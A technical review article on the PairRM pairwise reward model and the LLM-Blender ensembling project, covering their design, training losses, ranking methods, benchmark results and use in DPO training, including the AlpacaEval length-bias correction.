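# PairRM and LLM-Blender: a small open model that compares language model answers

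## Reward models and the LLM-Blender project

PairRM is a small open model that compares answers written by language models. Given an instruction and two candidate answers, it outputs a score for how much better one answer is than the other. Dongfu Jiang, Xiang Ren and Bill Yuchen Lin announced it on 10 November 2023, and anyone can download it from Hugging Face's *PairRM* page under the permissive MIT licence. It has about 0.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), far fewer than most of the chat models whose answers it compares. Developers have used it, rather than paid workers or GPT-4, to produce training data for chat models and to pick the best of several answers for a public leaderboard. It grew out of LLM-Blender, an earlier 2023 project in which the same three researchers combined the answers of eleven chat models.

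PairRM is a reward model, a model that predicts which answers people prefer. Developers can use it to train another model or to select among that model's outputs. Reward models usually learn from preference labels, which record which of two answers to a prompt a labeller preferred. The labeller can be a person or a model.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which samples n answers to the same prompt and keeps the one that the reward model ranks highest. Khairi, D’souza and colleagues (2025), in *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*, write this as $y^* = \arg\max_{y \in Y} S(y, x)$, where x is the prompt, Y the pool of answers and S the score. Best-of-n does not change the language model, and its result can never be better than the best answer in the pool. Direct preference optimization (DPO) instead trains the language model on preference labels, making the preferred answers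 more probable relative to the rejected ones, without a separate reinforcement learning stage.

Much of PairRM's reputation comes from the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. In this automatic test, a GPT-4 model compares a system's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and the system's win rate is how often its answers are preferred. Because the GPT-4 judge tends to favor long answers, the test's makers added a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for length statistically.

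### Eleven models and no clear winner

By spring 2023 there were many open chat models, most of them small and hastily tuned, and none was best at everything. In *LLM-BLENDER*, Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) ran eleven of them on 5,000 instructions and had ChatGPT compare the answers. Vicuna came first most often, but on only 21.22% of the instructions. Open Assistant had a better average rank than Vicuna but came first less often. Even Koala, whose average rank was middling, gave an answer at least as good as Vicuna's about 40% of the time.

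Anyone who uses only one model therefore misses many better answers. Jiang and colleagues, of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (AI2), the University of Southern California and Zhejiang University, wanted to recover those answers without training a new chat model. They presented the result that July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Toronto.

LLM-Blender works in three steps. First, each of the eleven models generates an answer to the user's instruction. PairRanker, a ranking module of about 400 million parameters, then compares the answers two at a time and combines the results into a full ranking. Finally, a second module called GenFuser uses the instruction and the top three answers to generate a new answer, which the user sees.

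LLM-Blender includes the last step because ranking can only choose among existing answers, and all eleven may contain mistakes. A fused answer might combine a correct fact from one candidate with a clearer explanation from another. GenFuser is a fine-tuned version of Flan-T5-XL, a Google model with 3 billion parameters. In training, it received three good candidates and learned to produce the reference answer, which the dataset treats as correct. Jiang and colleagues also tried a smaller Flan-T5, which did much worse, and a larger one, which was only slightly better and took longer to train.

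### MixInstruct

To train and test the two modules, Jiang and colleagues assembled a dataset called MixInstruct. It has 110,000 instructions with reference answers, drawn from four existing collections: 76,552 from GPT4All-LAION, 22,862 from Alpaca-GPT4, 7,584 from Dolly-15K and 3,002 from ShareGPT. They used 100,000 for training, 5,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing. The texts are short, with inputs averaging about 20 tokens (word pieces) and reference answers about 66.

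All eleven models answered every instruction, producing roughly 1.2 million candidate answers. Eleven answers form 55 possible pairs, and ChatGPT compared every pair for each test instruction, a total of 275,000 comparisons. It chose the better answer or declared the two equally good or equally bad. An answer's rank depends on how many of these comparisons it won. The training set had no such judgments, so Jiang and colleagues used automatic scores of how closely each candidate resembled the reference answer, eventually settling on BARTScore. PairRanker therefore learned from text similarity, and only its successor PairRM learned from preference labels.

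People wrote the reference answers in only one of MixInstruct's four collections, Dolly-15K. ChatGPT or GPT-4 wrote the rest, which make up 93% of the reference answers. Being close to the reference therefore usually means being close to what an OpenAI model would have written, which affects what one can conclude from the results.

### What the blend achieved

Jiang and colleagues treat the average rank in ChatGPT's comparisons, where lower is better, as their most important measure. SimCLS and SummaReranker are older rankers, originally for summaries, that use pointwise scoring, which means they score each answer separately.

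| Method | Average rank | Share of instructions in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the eleven | 6.14 | 29.05% |
| Vicuna | 4.13 | 52.88% |
| Open Assistant | 3.90 | 51.98% |
| SummaReranker | 3.66 | 57.54% |
| SimCLS | 3.50 | 60.72% |
| PairRanker alone | 3.20 | 65.12% |
| PairRanker with GenFuser | 3.01 | 68.59% |

(The paper's introduction gives 3.2 for the full system, which in the results table is the figure for PairRanker alone.)

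Most of the improvement in average rank came from selecting answers with PairRanker. Its picks ranked 0.70 places better on average than Open Assistant's answers, and fusing the top three answers with GenFuser added another 0.19. GenFuser's contribution looks larger in head-to-head comparisons with Vicuna, where PairRanker's picks were at least as good on 54.76% of instructions and the fused answers on 70.73%.

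PairRanker also did better than its training signal. A ranker that could see the reference answer and always chose the candidate with the highest BARTScore would have an average rank of 3.69 (lower is better). PairRanker, which had learned from BARTScore and saw no reference at test time, reached 3.20. The most likely explanation is that similarity to a single reference is a noisy measure of quality, and that some of the noise averages out over 100,000 examples.

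The ranker can also choose among several answers from a single model, which amounts to best-of-n selection. Jiang and colleagues used it this way in an earlier version of the project. On CommonGen, a task of writing a plausible sentence from a few given concepts, its choices raised GPT-3's score from 11.12 to 14.07, though it had never trained on GPT-3's outputs. A perfect choice from the same candidates would have scored 19.26, so the ranker achieved just over a third of the possible gain.

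All the ranks above come from ChatGPT. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would have been more reliable and comprehensive, but say they could not afford it on a large scale with so many models and answers. They call ChatGPT a good alternative, partly because, they say, it was given the reference answer when it compared two candidates. The prompt template in their appendix has no field for a reference answer, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT was given one.

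I would rather have people check GenFuser's share of the gain, because GenFuser learned to imitate reference answers that came mostly from ChatGPT and GPT-4, and ChatGPT then graded its output.

The fused answers scored higher on BERTScore, another measure of similarity to the references, than even the best possible pick from the eleven candidates (79.09 against 77.67). That could mean that the fused answers were better, or that GenFuser had learned to imitate ChatGPT's style and ChatGPT favored that style in its judgments. Distinguishing between these explanations would require human judges.

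### Ensembling after LLM-Blender

Later researchers kept LLM-Blender as a baseline, but its advantage mostly disappeared with stronger models. *FusionFactory* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 14 tasks with 20 open models, ranging from 7 billion to 671 billion parameters. LLM-Blender averaged 0.603, compared with 0.600 for the best single model. The gain came almost entirely from reading comprehension, where LLM-Blender scored 0.918 against 0.872. It was slightly ahead on code and behind the best single model in the other four domains, including mathematics. *FusionFactory*'s own method, which gives a model short reasoning templates drawn from other models' past answers, scored 0.615.

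LLM-Blender did worse in *AdaFuse* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which tested it with just two models, Llama-3.1-8B and the generally weaker Mistral-7B. Llama alone averaged 57.92 over six benchmarks, while LLM-Blender's six scores average about 55.5 (the paper prints 54.97). LLM-Blender would have come out slightly ahead without GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which Llama alone scored 81.05, Mistral 61.71 and the blend 62.55. Mistral's weakness seems a more likely cause of the low GSM8K score than GenFuser, the old 3-billion-parameter model that rewrites the better models' answers. The three other ensemble methods used as baselines in the paper have no GenFuser, and they also scored below 68 on GSM8K.

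In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to mix different models. They studied Mixture-of-Agents, a 2024 method in which several models propose answers and a large chat model, in GenFuser's role, writes the final one. Fusing answers improved results on AlpacaEval 2.0, but answers from different models helped less than repeated answers from the best one. The best single model had a length-controlled win rate of 53.1%. Fusing answers from six different models raised that to 59.1%, while fusing six answers from the best model alone raised it to 65.7%.

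Li and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between quality and diversity. Across some 70 mixtures per benchmark, both the average accuracy of the proposing models and the variety of their answers were associated with better results, but accuracy mattered more on all three benchmarks. The other five models in the AlpacaEval experiment scored between 25.4% and 43.9% on their own, so each one lowered the average. Li and colleagues also built a test to favour mixing, which combined three subjects and used a different specialist model for each. There, the two best mixtures beat repeated sampling from the best all-round model by only 0.17 and 0.35 points. LLM-Blender has some protection against weak answers that plain Mixture-of-Agents lacks, because PairRanker discards eight of the eleven answers before GenFuser combines the rest, but how much this helps depends on the ranker.

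Choosing between different models' answers can still outperform the best single model if the judging is good enough. In *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) object that LLM-Blender is hard to apply to new tasks because it needs task-specific training data and an extra fine-tuned model. In their method, four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters grade one another's answers, and the answer with the highest average grade wins. The method averaged 67.4 on four benchmarks, against 62.7 for the best of the four models alone. Eight earlier ensemble methods in the same comparison, which did not include LLM-Blender, scored between 53.8 and 60.5.

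Researchers still disagree about whether to write a new answer or just pick one. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) cites earlier findings that fusing answers often just copies one of them, and reports that selection can do equally well. Khairi and colleagues, at Cohere Labs, found that fusing can do better with a much bigger fuser. They had Cohere's 111-billion-parameter Command A fuse five answers from a single model, and compared the result with best-of-n on the same five. For Command A's own answers to open-ended prompts, fusing won in 9 of 11 languages. In translation into German, Russian and Chinese, it beat even the best of the five candidates, which no ranker could do. Fusing was weaker on mathematics, and the researchers saw signs that a fuser without special training has to be above a certain size to work at all.

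Vendors have meanwhile revived the idea for the newest models. LiteLLM's *Model Fusion* reports that a fusion of Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 solved 14 of 21 agent tasks at a total cost of $91.64, while Fable 5 alone solved 9 for $67.13. LiteLLM did not include a run that fused several answers from Fable 5 alone, though fusing one model's answers beat the mixture in Li and colleagues' experiment.

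## How PairRM compares two answers

Most reward models use pointwise scoring, f(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is a single answer. To compare two answers, a developer runs the model on each and subtracts one score from the other. PairRM uses pairwise comparison, f(x, y₁, y₂). It takes the prompt and both answers together, and its output measures only how the first answer compares with the second.

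Pointwise models usually learn from pairs too. In the standard approach, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sets out, each answer i gets a score $r_i$, and the probability that people prefer answer i to answer j is

$$P(i > j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the preference labels, but the network scores each answer separately. Jiang and colleagues thought this was a weakness when all the answers are fairly good, since even people find it hard to judge an answer without another to compare it with. They expected the problem to be worst for short answers, where a difference of a few words can matter a lot.

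### One sequence, two scores

PairRM and PairRanker share a basic design. Both start from DeBERTa-v3-large, a text encoder from Microsoft. A text encoder is a network that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers) and does not generate text.

The software first joins the instruction and the two answers into one sequence, with a special marker before each. DeBERTa then processes the sequence through many layers of attention, which update each token's vector using the vectors of the other tokens. This lets the network compare a word in one answer directly with the other answer and the instruction. After the last layer, the vectors at the three markers serve as summaries of the instruction and the two answers.

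A small network then takes the instruction's vector together with the first answer's vector and outputs a score, $s^i_{(i,j)}$. It does the same for the second answer, which gives $s^j_{(i,j)}$. The difference between them,

$$s_{ij} = s^i_{(i,j)} - s^j_{(i,j)},$$

is the model's confidence that answer i is better than answer j. A positive number favors the first answer and a negative number the second.

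PairRanker's small network has five layers. Jiang and colleagues also tried leaving out the instruction's vector, and averaging over tokens instead of using the markers, but the version above worked best. Training took two days on a single graphics processor.

LLM-Blender's guide to a version of PairRM for Hugging Face's standard software includes two toy examples. For the message "hello!", PairRM compares "hi!" with an obscenity and outputs 1.90, correctly favoring the first reply. For "I love you!", it compares "I hate you!" with "I love you, too!" and outputs −1.25, correctly favoring the second.

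### The training loss

Training works by reducing a quantity called the loss. Jiang and colleagues print PairRanker's loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_Q = -z_i \log \sigma(s^i_{(i,j)}) - z_j \log \sigma(s^j_{(i,j)}),$$

where $z_i$ is 1 and $z_j$ is 0 if answer i is at least as close to the reference answer as answer j, and the reverse otherwise. Q is the measure of closeness.

Training with this formula exactly as printed would not make the model learn to compare answers. The worse answer's term has a weight of zero, so giving that answer a high score does not increase the loss, and a network could bring the loss close to zero by giving every answer a huge score. Ordinary binary cross-entropy, which the researchers name as their loss in an appendix, also includes a term $-(1 - z)\log(1 - \sigma(s))$ for each answer, which pushes the worse answer's score down. The researchers probably used this term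 in training and left it out of the printed formula.

The released models seem to use a different loss again. Jiang's *pair-ranker / config.json*, the settings file for PairRanker, has "instructgpt" as the loss type, and PairRM's settings have the same entry. InstructGPT was OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, and the loss for its reward model was

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(s^w - s^l),$$

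with w for the better answer and l for the worse one. Only the difference between the scores matters here, so raising both of them gains nothing. If PairRM learned this way, then $\sigma(s_{ij})$ is its estimate of the probability that a labeller would prefer answer i. The toy outputs above would then mean 87% for "hi!" and 78% for "I love you, too!", which is not very confident for such easy cases.

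### The order of the answers

With pointwise scoring, swapping two answers only reverses the sign of the difference between their scores. When the encoder processes both answers together, its output also depends on each token's position, so swapping them can change the size of the result too. The same pair can get 1.2 in one order and −0.8 in the other, and the swap can even change which answer wins.

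Jiang and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers in training to make the ranker more consistent. In a test on news summaries, PairRanker then picked the same answer more than 90% of the time when the order was swapped. It was better at judging pairs that were far apart in the true ranking, so when it changed its choice, the answers were probably similar in quality in most cases. The researchers have not given an equivalent figure for PairRM.

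Chat models have the same position bias when developers use them as judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues examined 15 such judges on more than 150,000 evaluations and regard the bias as a threat to their reliability. Hugging Face's library of training tools, TRL, includes a PairRM judge, and the *TRL documentation* describes an option to shuffle the answers before judging. Shuffling prevents one system from always benefiting from being shown first, but the order can still make any single verdict wrong.

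Running the model in both orders is a more effective way to reduce position bias. If appearing first adds a fixed bonus b to the real difference d, one order gives $s_{ij} = d + b$ and the other gives $s_{ji} = -d + b$. Subtracting the second score from the first cancels the bonus and leaves 2d. This takes twice as much computation, and it may not cancel a bias that varies with the content of the answers.

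### From comparisons to a ranking

Best-of-n needs a single winner from n answers, and PairRM judges only two at a time. Jiang and colleagues proposed three ways to combine the comparisons:

- **MaxLogits** adds up the strength of each answer's wins and losses against all the others, in both orders: $s_i = \sum_j (s_{ij} - s_{ji})$.
- **MaxWins** uses the same comparisons but only counts how many each answer wins.
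- **A single bubble pass** puts the answers in random order and takes the first as the provisional winner. It then compares the provisional winner with each remaining answer in turn, and the better one goes on to the next comparison.

For 16 answers, MaxLogits and MaxWins need 16 × 15 = 240 ordered comparisons. The bubble pass needs 15 comparisons, or 30 runs of the model under the researchers' rule, which uses both orders each time. A pointwise model needs 16 runs. Adding a seventeenth answer takes one more run with a pointwise model and 32 more with full pairwise comparison. The comparisons in the full set don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel.

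The bubble pass takes less computation and scores nearly as well as the other two methods. Jiang and colleagues used PairRanker to choose among news summaries by PEGASUS, a summarization model. This raised the score for word overlap with the reference summaries from 44.56 to 47.39 with MaxLogits, and to 47.29 with either of the other methods. On CommonGen, the sentence-writing task, the bubble pass scored 15.93 for the outputs of a T5 model, MaxWins 15.91 and MaxLogits 15.86. The researchers describe MaxLogits as "much better than MaxWins", but the differences in these scores are small. Its clearest lead was on GPT-3's CommonGen outputs, at 14.07 against 13.76.

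The paper uses MaxLogits by default. Jiang and colleagues' code offers "full" and "bubble" modes, and the settings files for PairRanker and PairRM both select "bubble".

### When the comparisons go in a circle

The three methods can disagree badly when the comparisons form a cycle. Suppose that a ranker gives these scores to three answers, A, B and C:

| Pair | Score in this order | Score in the reverse order | Winner |
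|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1.2 | −0.8 | A |
| B, C | 0.9 | −1.1 | B |
| C, A | 0.7 | −0.5 | C |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, and each result is the same in both orders. Subtracting the reverse score from the first one gives a margin of 2.0 for A over B, 2.0 for B over C, and 1.2 for C over A. The MaxLogits totals are therefore 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8 for A, 0 for B, and −0.8 for C, so A wins. Under MaxWins, all three tie with two wins each.

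When A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, the bubble pass picks whichever answer comes last. For example, if the order is A, B, C, then A beats B but loses to C. The starting order is random, so the winner is random too.

A pointwise model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot produce a cycle in which A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. This is an advantage if every answer has a true quality on a single scale, because any cycle is then a mistake. Such mistakes would be most likely among answers of nearly equal quality.

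The opposing view is that preferences combine several people or several criteria, and such combinations can form a cycle without any error. The documentation of Scorio, a software library for ranking models, gives an example in which three models attempt three questions twice each. The first model gets 2, 0 and 1 attempts right, the second gets 1, 2 and 0, and the third gets 0, 1 and 2. The first model beats the second on two of the three questions, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two. Copeland's rule, which scores each model by its wins minus its losses, gives a three-way tie. Preference labels from a crowd can also form a cycle even if each person is consistent, and a pointwise model would lose that cycle because it has to place all the answers on a single scale.

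Jiang and colleagues do not report how often PairRanker produces cycles, or whether people's preferences form the same cycles. Most of the cycles seem more likely to come from noise than from people's preferences, because up to a tenth of PairRanker's results reversed when the two answers swapped places.

### New training data

The change from PairRanker to PairRM was mostly a change of data. In place of BARTScore's similarity scores, PairRM learned from six datasets of preference labels. LLM-Blender lists them on the model card, the page that documents PairRM:

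| Dataset | What it compares | Labeller |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summarization feedback | Summaries | People |
| OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons | Answers based on web searches | People |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Chatbot replies, for helpfulness and harmlessness | People |
| LMSYS's Chatbot Arena conversations | Replies from two anonymous chatbots | Visitors to the website |
| OpenBMB's UltraFeedback | Answers from many chat models | GPT-4 |
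| Dahoas's synthetic GPT-J pairs | Answers to instructions | None (synthetic) |

The last two of the six datasets do not contain human preferences, although the model card says they do. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, and the sixth set is synthetic, as its name indicates. (The card for the Hugging Face version names a different dataset by Dahoas, also synthetic.) PairRM therefore learned partly what people prefer and partly what GPT-4 prefers. LLM-Blender does not give the proportions, but UltraFeedback's share could be large, since it has four answers to each prompt, which make six pairs.

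The data may also have contained errors. The Hugging Face user maywell, who retrained the model, reports in *Better Implementation of PairRM* that they removed a "decent amount" of empty answers from the original dataset.

### Longer answers

PairRanker accepted at most 128 tokens of the instruction and 128 of each answer. That was enough for most of MixInstruct, whose texts are short, but not for the much longer answers that chat models often give. PairRM accepts up to 1,224 tokens of the instruction and 412 of each answer, for a total of 2,048.

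In practice, the limit for each answer is usually higher than 412 tokens. In the code that LLM-Blender provides for the Hugging Face version, the two answers share whatever space the instruction leaves. A 48-token instruction leaves 2,000 tokens, or 1,000 for each answer. The limit falls to 412 only when the instruction uses the full 1,224 tokens it is allowed.

The code cuts off the end of any answer that is still too long. If two answers are long calculations with the result at the end, PairRM could have to choose between them without seeing either result. Conversations reach the length limit sooner because the code joins all of a chatbot's turns into one "answer" before the comparison. According to maywell, the original software also cut off the end of long instructions, so a long conversation given as the instruction would lose the user's latest question.

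### Accuracy on three tests

LLM-Blender reports how often PairRM agreed with the labels in three sets of comparisons. The first, Auto-J's test, covers eight kinds of task, including coding and creative writing. The second, HHH alignment, covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The third contains people's judgments of chatbot answers to MT-Bench, a collection of conversation questions. UltraRM, a pointwise reward model from the makers of UltraFeedback, has over 30 times as many parameters as PairRM.

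| Test | PairRM (0.4 billion) | UltraRM (13 billion) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J | 59.05% | 59.85% | 61.9% |
| HHH alignment | 84.62% | 83.71% | 88.69% |
| MT-Bench human judgments | 59% | 56% | 63.87% |

UltraRM's narrow lead over PairRM on Auto-J is probably a copying error. Its overall score of 59.85% is identical to its score in one of the eight categories, language-processing tasks. The category scores imply that PairRM judged 822 of the test's 1,392 pairs correctly and UltraRM 821, which would put UltraRM at 58.98%. The two models are effectively tied on Auto-J and also very close on HHH alignment, where PairRM leads by two pairs out of 221.

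Random guessing scores 34.26% on MT-Bench rather than 50%, presumably because the labels include ties as a third possible verdict. Accuracies near 60% are therefore further above chance on MT-Bench than they look. PairRM's comparison function only returns whether the first answer is better, so it would get every tie wrong.

LLM-Blender concludes that PairRM's performance "approaches" GPT-4's. That is a fair description of the average scores, which differ by about three to five points, though the last two tests used the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The gap varies by task. On Auto-J's coding questions, PairRM scored 58.33% and GPT-4 scored 69.2%, while on exam questions PairRM was slightly ahead, at 52.78% to 51.4%.

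Two of the tests also resemble PairRM's training data. Anthropic made both the HHH alignment test and the HH-RLHF training set, and LMSYS made both the MT-Bench judgments and the Chatbot Arena training set. Similar prompts and labellers would be enough to help PairRM on these tests, even if none of the test pairs were in its training data.

### Does reading answers together help?

LLM-Blender attributes PairRM's accuracy to reading both answers together and to the quality of the preference data. The better evidence for reading them together comes from the 2023 paper, in which Jiang and colleagues compared PairRanker with pointwise rankers on MixInstruct. PairRanker's correlation with ChatGPT's ranking of the answers was 46.98 (100 is perfect agreement), compared with 41.13 for SummaReranker and 39.89 for SimCLS.

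In the paper's experiments on older tasks, PairRanker's advantage was largest for short texts, which fits the argument that joint reading helps mainly with small differences. For the T5 model's short CommonGen sentences, the model's default output scored 15.48. PairRanker raised the score to 15.86, while both pointwise rankers lowered it, SummaReranker to 15.29 and SimCLS to 14.99. In Chinese-to-English translation, SummaReranker raised the score from 19.29 to 19.40 and PairRanker raised it to 20.47. For news summaries, which are longer, the scores were almost equal, at 47.16 for SummaReranker and 47.39 for PairRanker.

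This is good evidence, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of joint reading. SummaReranker was also trained on a different task, separating the best candidate from all the rest, and the paper does not specify which base model SummaReranker used.

PairRM's own results are much weaker evidence about the effect of reading two answers together. PairRM and UltraRM differ in size, base model and training data as well as in how they read answers, so any of these differences could explain why the smaller PairRM performs about as well. LLM-Blender does not report a direct test, which would train DeBERTa-v3-large twice on the same six datasets, once to score answers separately and once to compare them.

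Joint reading also limits how developers can use PairRM. Conventional reinforcement learning requires a separate reward for each answer, but PairRM can only score an answer relative to another. DPO avoids this problem because it only requires data on which of two answers is better.

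## PairRM as a source of cheap preference labels

Developers used PairRM to label preference data and to select answers in best-of-n sampling. For labelling, a chat model writes several answers to each prompt, PairRM ranks them, and the developer turns the ranking into preference labels for DPO. In best-of-n, PairRM picks the answer that the user sees. The model card, LLM-Blender's *Pairwise Reward Model for LLMs (PairRM)*, recommends it for both. Developers train on the labels once, whereas best-of-n requires n answers to every question.

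The usual labellers were people and GPT-4. People are slow and expensive, and OpenAI charges for every call to GPT-4. PairRM is free and small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card, so only computing time limits how many pairs a developer can label. If its labels were nearly as good as GPT-4's, as LLM-Blender's accuracy figures suggested, small teams could afford preference training, which had mostly been limited to large companies.

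### The DPO loss

For a prompt x with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training would write answer y, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for a frozen copy from before training. Δ(y) measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable answer y has become. The loss falls when Δ rises for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The function σ is the same as in a reward model's loss. The constant β controls how far the model moves from the frozen copy. With a smaller β, the model has to change its probabilities more to reduce the loss by the same amount.

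At the start of training the two models are identical, so Δ is zero for both answers and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The difference inside σ is then 0.1 × (0.693 + 0.693) = 0.139, and the loss falls to about 0.626.

The DPO formula uses which answer PairRM preferred, but not by how much. DPO treats a pair scored 0.1 the same way as a pair scored 3, so a nearly even comparison counts as much as a clear win. The loss also depends only on the gap between $\Delta(y_w)$ and $\Delta(y_l)$. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, cite earlier work in which DPO made rejected answers less probable but barely changed the probability of the preferred ones.

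### Snorkel's model

The best-known use of PairRM came from Snorkel AI (2024), a company that sells software for producing training data. On 24 January it announced that its 7-billion-parameter model had taken second place on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, behind GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo is the test's baseline and scores 50% by definition, so Snorkel's model ranked first among the models compared against it.

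Snorkel had a commercial reason to try this because it sells an alternative to labelling by hand. Its customers normally build their own reward models, but the company reasoned that a general-purpose model like PairRM would be good enough for a general-purpose test. Snorkel chose DPO over reinforcement learning partly because its earlier reinforcement learning runs had been unstable and sometimes produced very repetitive text.

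The Snorkel AI recipe takes its prompts from UltraFeedback but uses none of the answers in that dataset. Each round has four steps:

1. The current model writes five answers to each of 20,000 prompts. In the first round this is Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open chat model from the French company Mistral.
2. PairRM ranks the five answers.
3. Snorkel keeps the top answer as the preferred one and the bottom answer as the rejected one, and drops the other three.
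4. DPO trains the model on these 20,000 pairs, and the new model goes into the next round with a fresh set of prompts.

Snorkel ran three rounds and generated new answers in each, so the labels always compared answers that the current model might write. Pairing the top- and bottom-ranked of five answers also makes near-ties less common than pairing two at random.

Wu and colleagues, who copied this setup, ranked each answer by its average PairRM score against the K = 5 answers in its group:

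$$\bar{s}(y_i) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} s(y_i, y_k).$$

Each answer is listed first in all of its own comparisons here, so a constant bonus for being listed first would raise all five averages equally and leave the ranking unchanged.

Five answers make 5 × 4 = 20 ordered comparisons per prompt, or 400,000 per round and 1.2 million over three rounds. A single bubble pass would need fewer comparisons, but it finds only the best answer, and DPO also needs a bad one. The same procedure with GPT-4 as the labeller would have taken 1.2 million paid calls. A person who needed two minutes to pick the best and worst of five answers would have spent 2,000 hours on the 60,000 prompts, about a year of full-time work.

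Comparing answers in pairs cancels much of the computation PairRM saves by being small. UltraRM has about 32 times as many parameters, but it scores answers one at a time and would need only five runs per prompt. PairRM needs 20 runs, each with two answers, so it processes about eight times as much text. Its saving in computation is therefore closer to fourfold than thirtyfold, but its saving in memory is unaffected.

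### Results on AlpacaEval 2.0

Wu and colleagues list the scores of the original Mistral model and Snorkel's version, each with a single answer per instruction and with PairRM choosing the best of 16:

| System | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 14.72% | 17.11% | 1,676 |
| Mistral, best-of-16 | 17.94% | 22.45% | 1,529 |
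| Snorkel | 30.22% | 26.39% | 2,736 |
| Snorkel, best-of-16 | 34.86% | 29.97% | 2,616 |

Training on PairRM's labels doubled the win rate, and best-of-16 then added almost five points. These are large gains for a model of this size with no human labels beyond those PairRM was trained on. But the answers also became 63% longer, and the test's judge was known to score long answers higher. Controlling for length reduces the gain from training to 9.3 points, down from 15.5.

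Best-of-16 looks better when we control for length. Without any training, it raised the original model's length-controlled win rate by 5.3 points, more than half the gain from three rounds of DPO. However, it requires generating sixteen answers to every question and comparing them.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, used a simpler version of the same method, with one round instead of three. They also had Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 write five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and had PairRM pick the top and bottom ones. Ordinary DPO on these labels brought the length-controlled win rate to 26.8%, about the same as Snorkel's. The answers averaged 1,808 characters, only 8% longer than the original model's. Most or all of the real improvement therefore seems possible without the extra length or the second and third rounds.

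### The length correction

In Snorkel AI's *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we’re not there anymore)* (April 2024), the machine learning engineer Hoang Tran writes that both AlpacaEval and PairRM favored longer answers, and that this pushed Snorkel's model toward writing them. Snorkel had asked AlpacaEval's maintainers to adjust scores for length, and when they did, Snorkel's best-of-16 entry fell from 34.9% to 30.0%.

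Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe the correction. They fit a logistic regression to the GPT-4 judge's verdicts, which predicts the probability that model m beats the baseline b on instruction x:

$$\sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b} \tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right).$$

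$\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$ stand for the general quality of the two models. The tanh term accounts for the difference in length between their answers, $z_m$ and $z_b$, divided by the standard deviation of such differences. Since tanh flattens out, a thousand extra characters count for less than ten times as much as a hundred. The last term allows for instructions that suit one model better than the other. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over the 805 instructions. This average estimates how often the judge would have preferred the model's answers if they had been as long as the baseline's.

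Before length control, a developer could change a model's score substantially just by changing the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues told it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. Length control narrowed that range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the leaderboard's correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction is imperfect because some questions need long answers and a model may deserve credit for giving them, but the new scores are clearly better.

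It hit systems that used PairRM unusually hard. Dubois and colleagues print the before and after scores of fifteen leading systems, three of which have PairRM in their names:

| Entry | Average length | Win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO-best-of-16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% |
| pairrm-Yi-34B-Chat | 2,195 | 31.2% | 28.8% |

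Only these three of the fifteen entries scored lower, and each dropped eight places. The second entry's name suggests it used KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from answers marked good or bad rather than from pairs. The third is probably a best-of-n entry by PairRM's creators, since LLM-Blender advertises its results on the leaderboard.

### Does PairRM favor long answers?

Those three entries and Snorkel's own account are decent but circumstantial evidence that it does. Two of the entries started from a Mistral model and may have shared much of their training data, and Yi-34B-Chat may have written long answers before PairRM was involved.

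The best-of-16 results, however, suggest that PairRM does not systematically favor longer answers. If it did, its picks should be longer than a typical answer, but in Wu and colleagues' table they are shorter for Mistral (1,529 characters against 1,676) and for Snorkel's model (2,616 against 2,736). For three models that Wu and colleagues trained with their own method, the picks were longer, but only by 11 to 46 characters. This evidence is weakened by comparing the picks with a separate run of single answers. The average length of all sixteen candidates would be a better baseline, especially if the two runs used different sampling settings.

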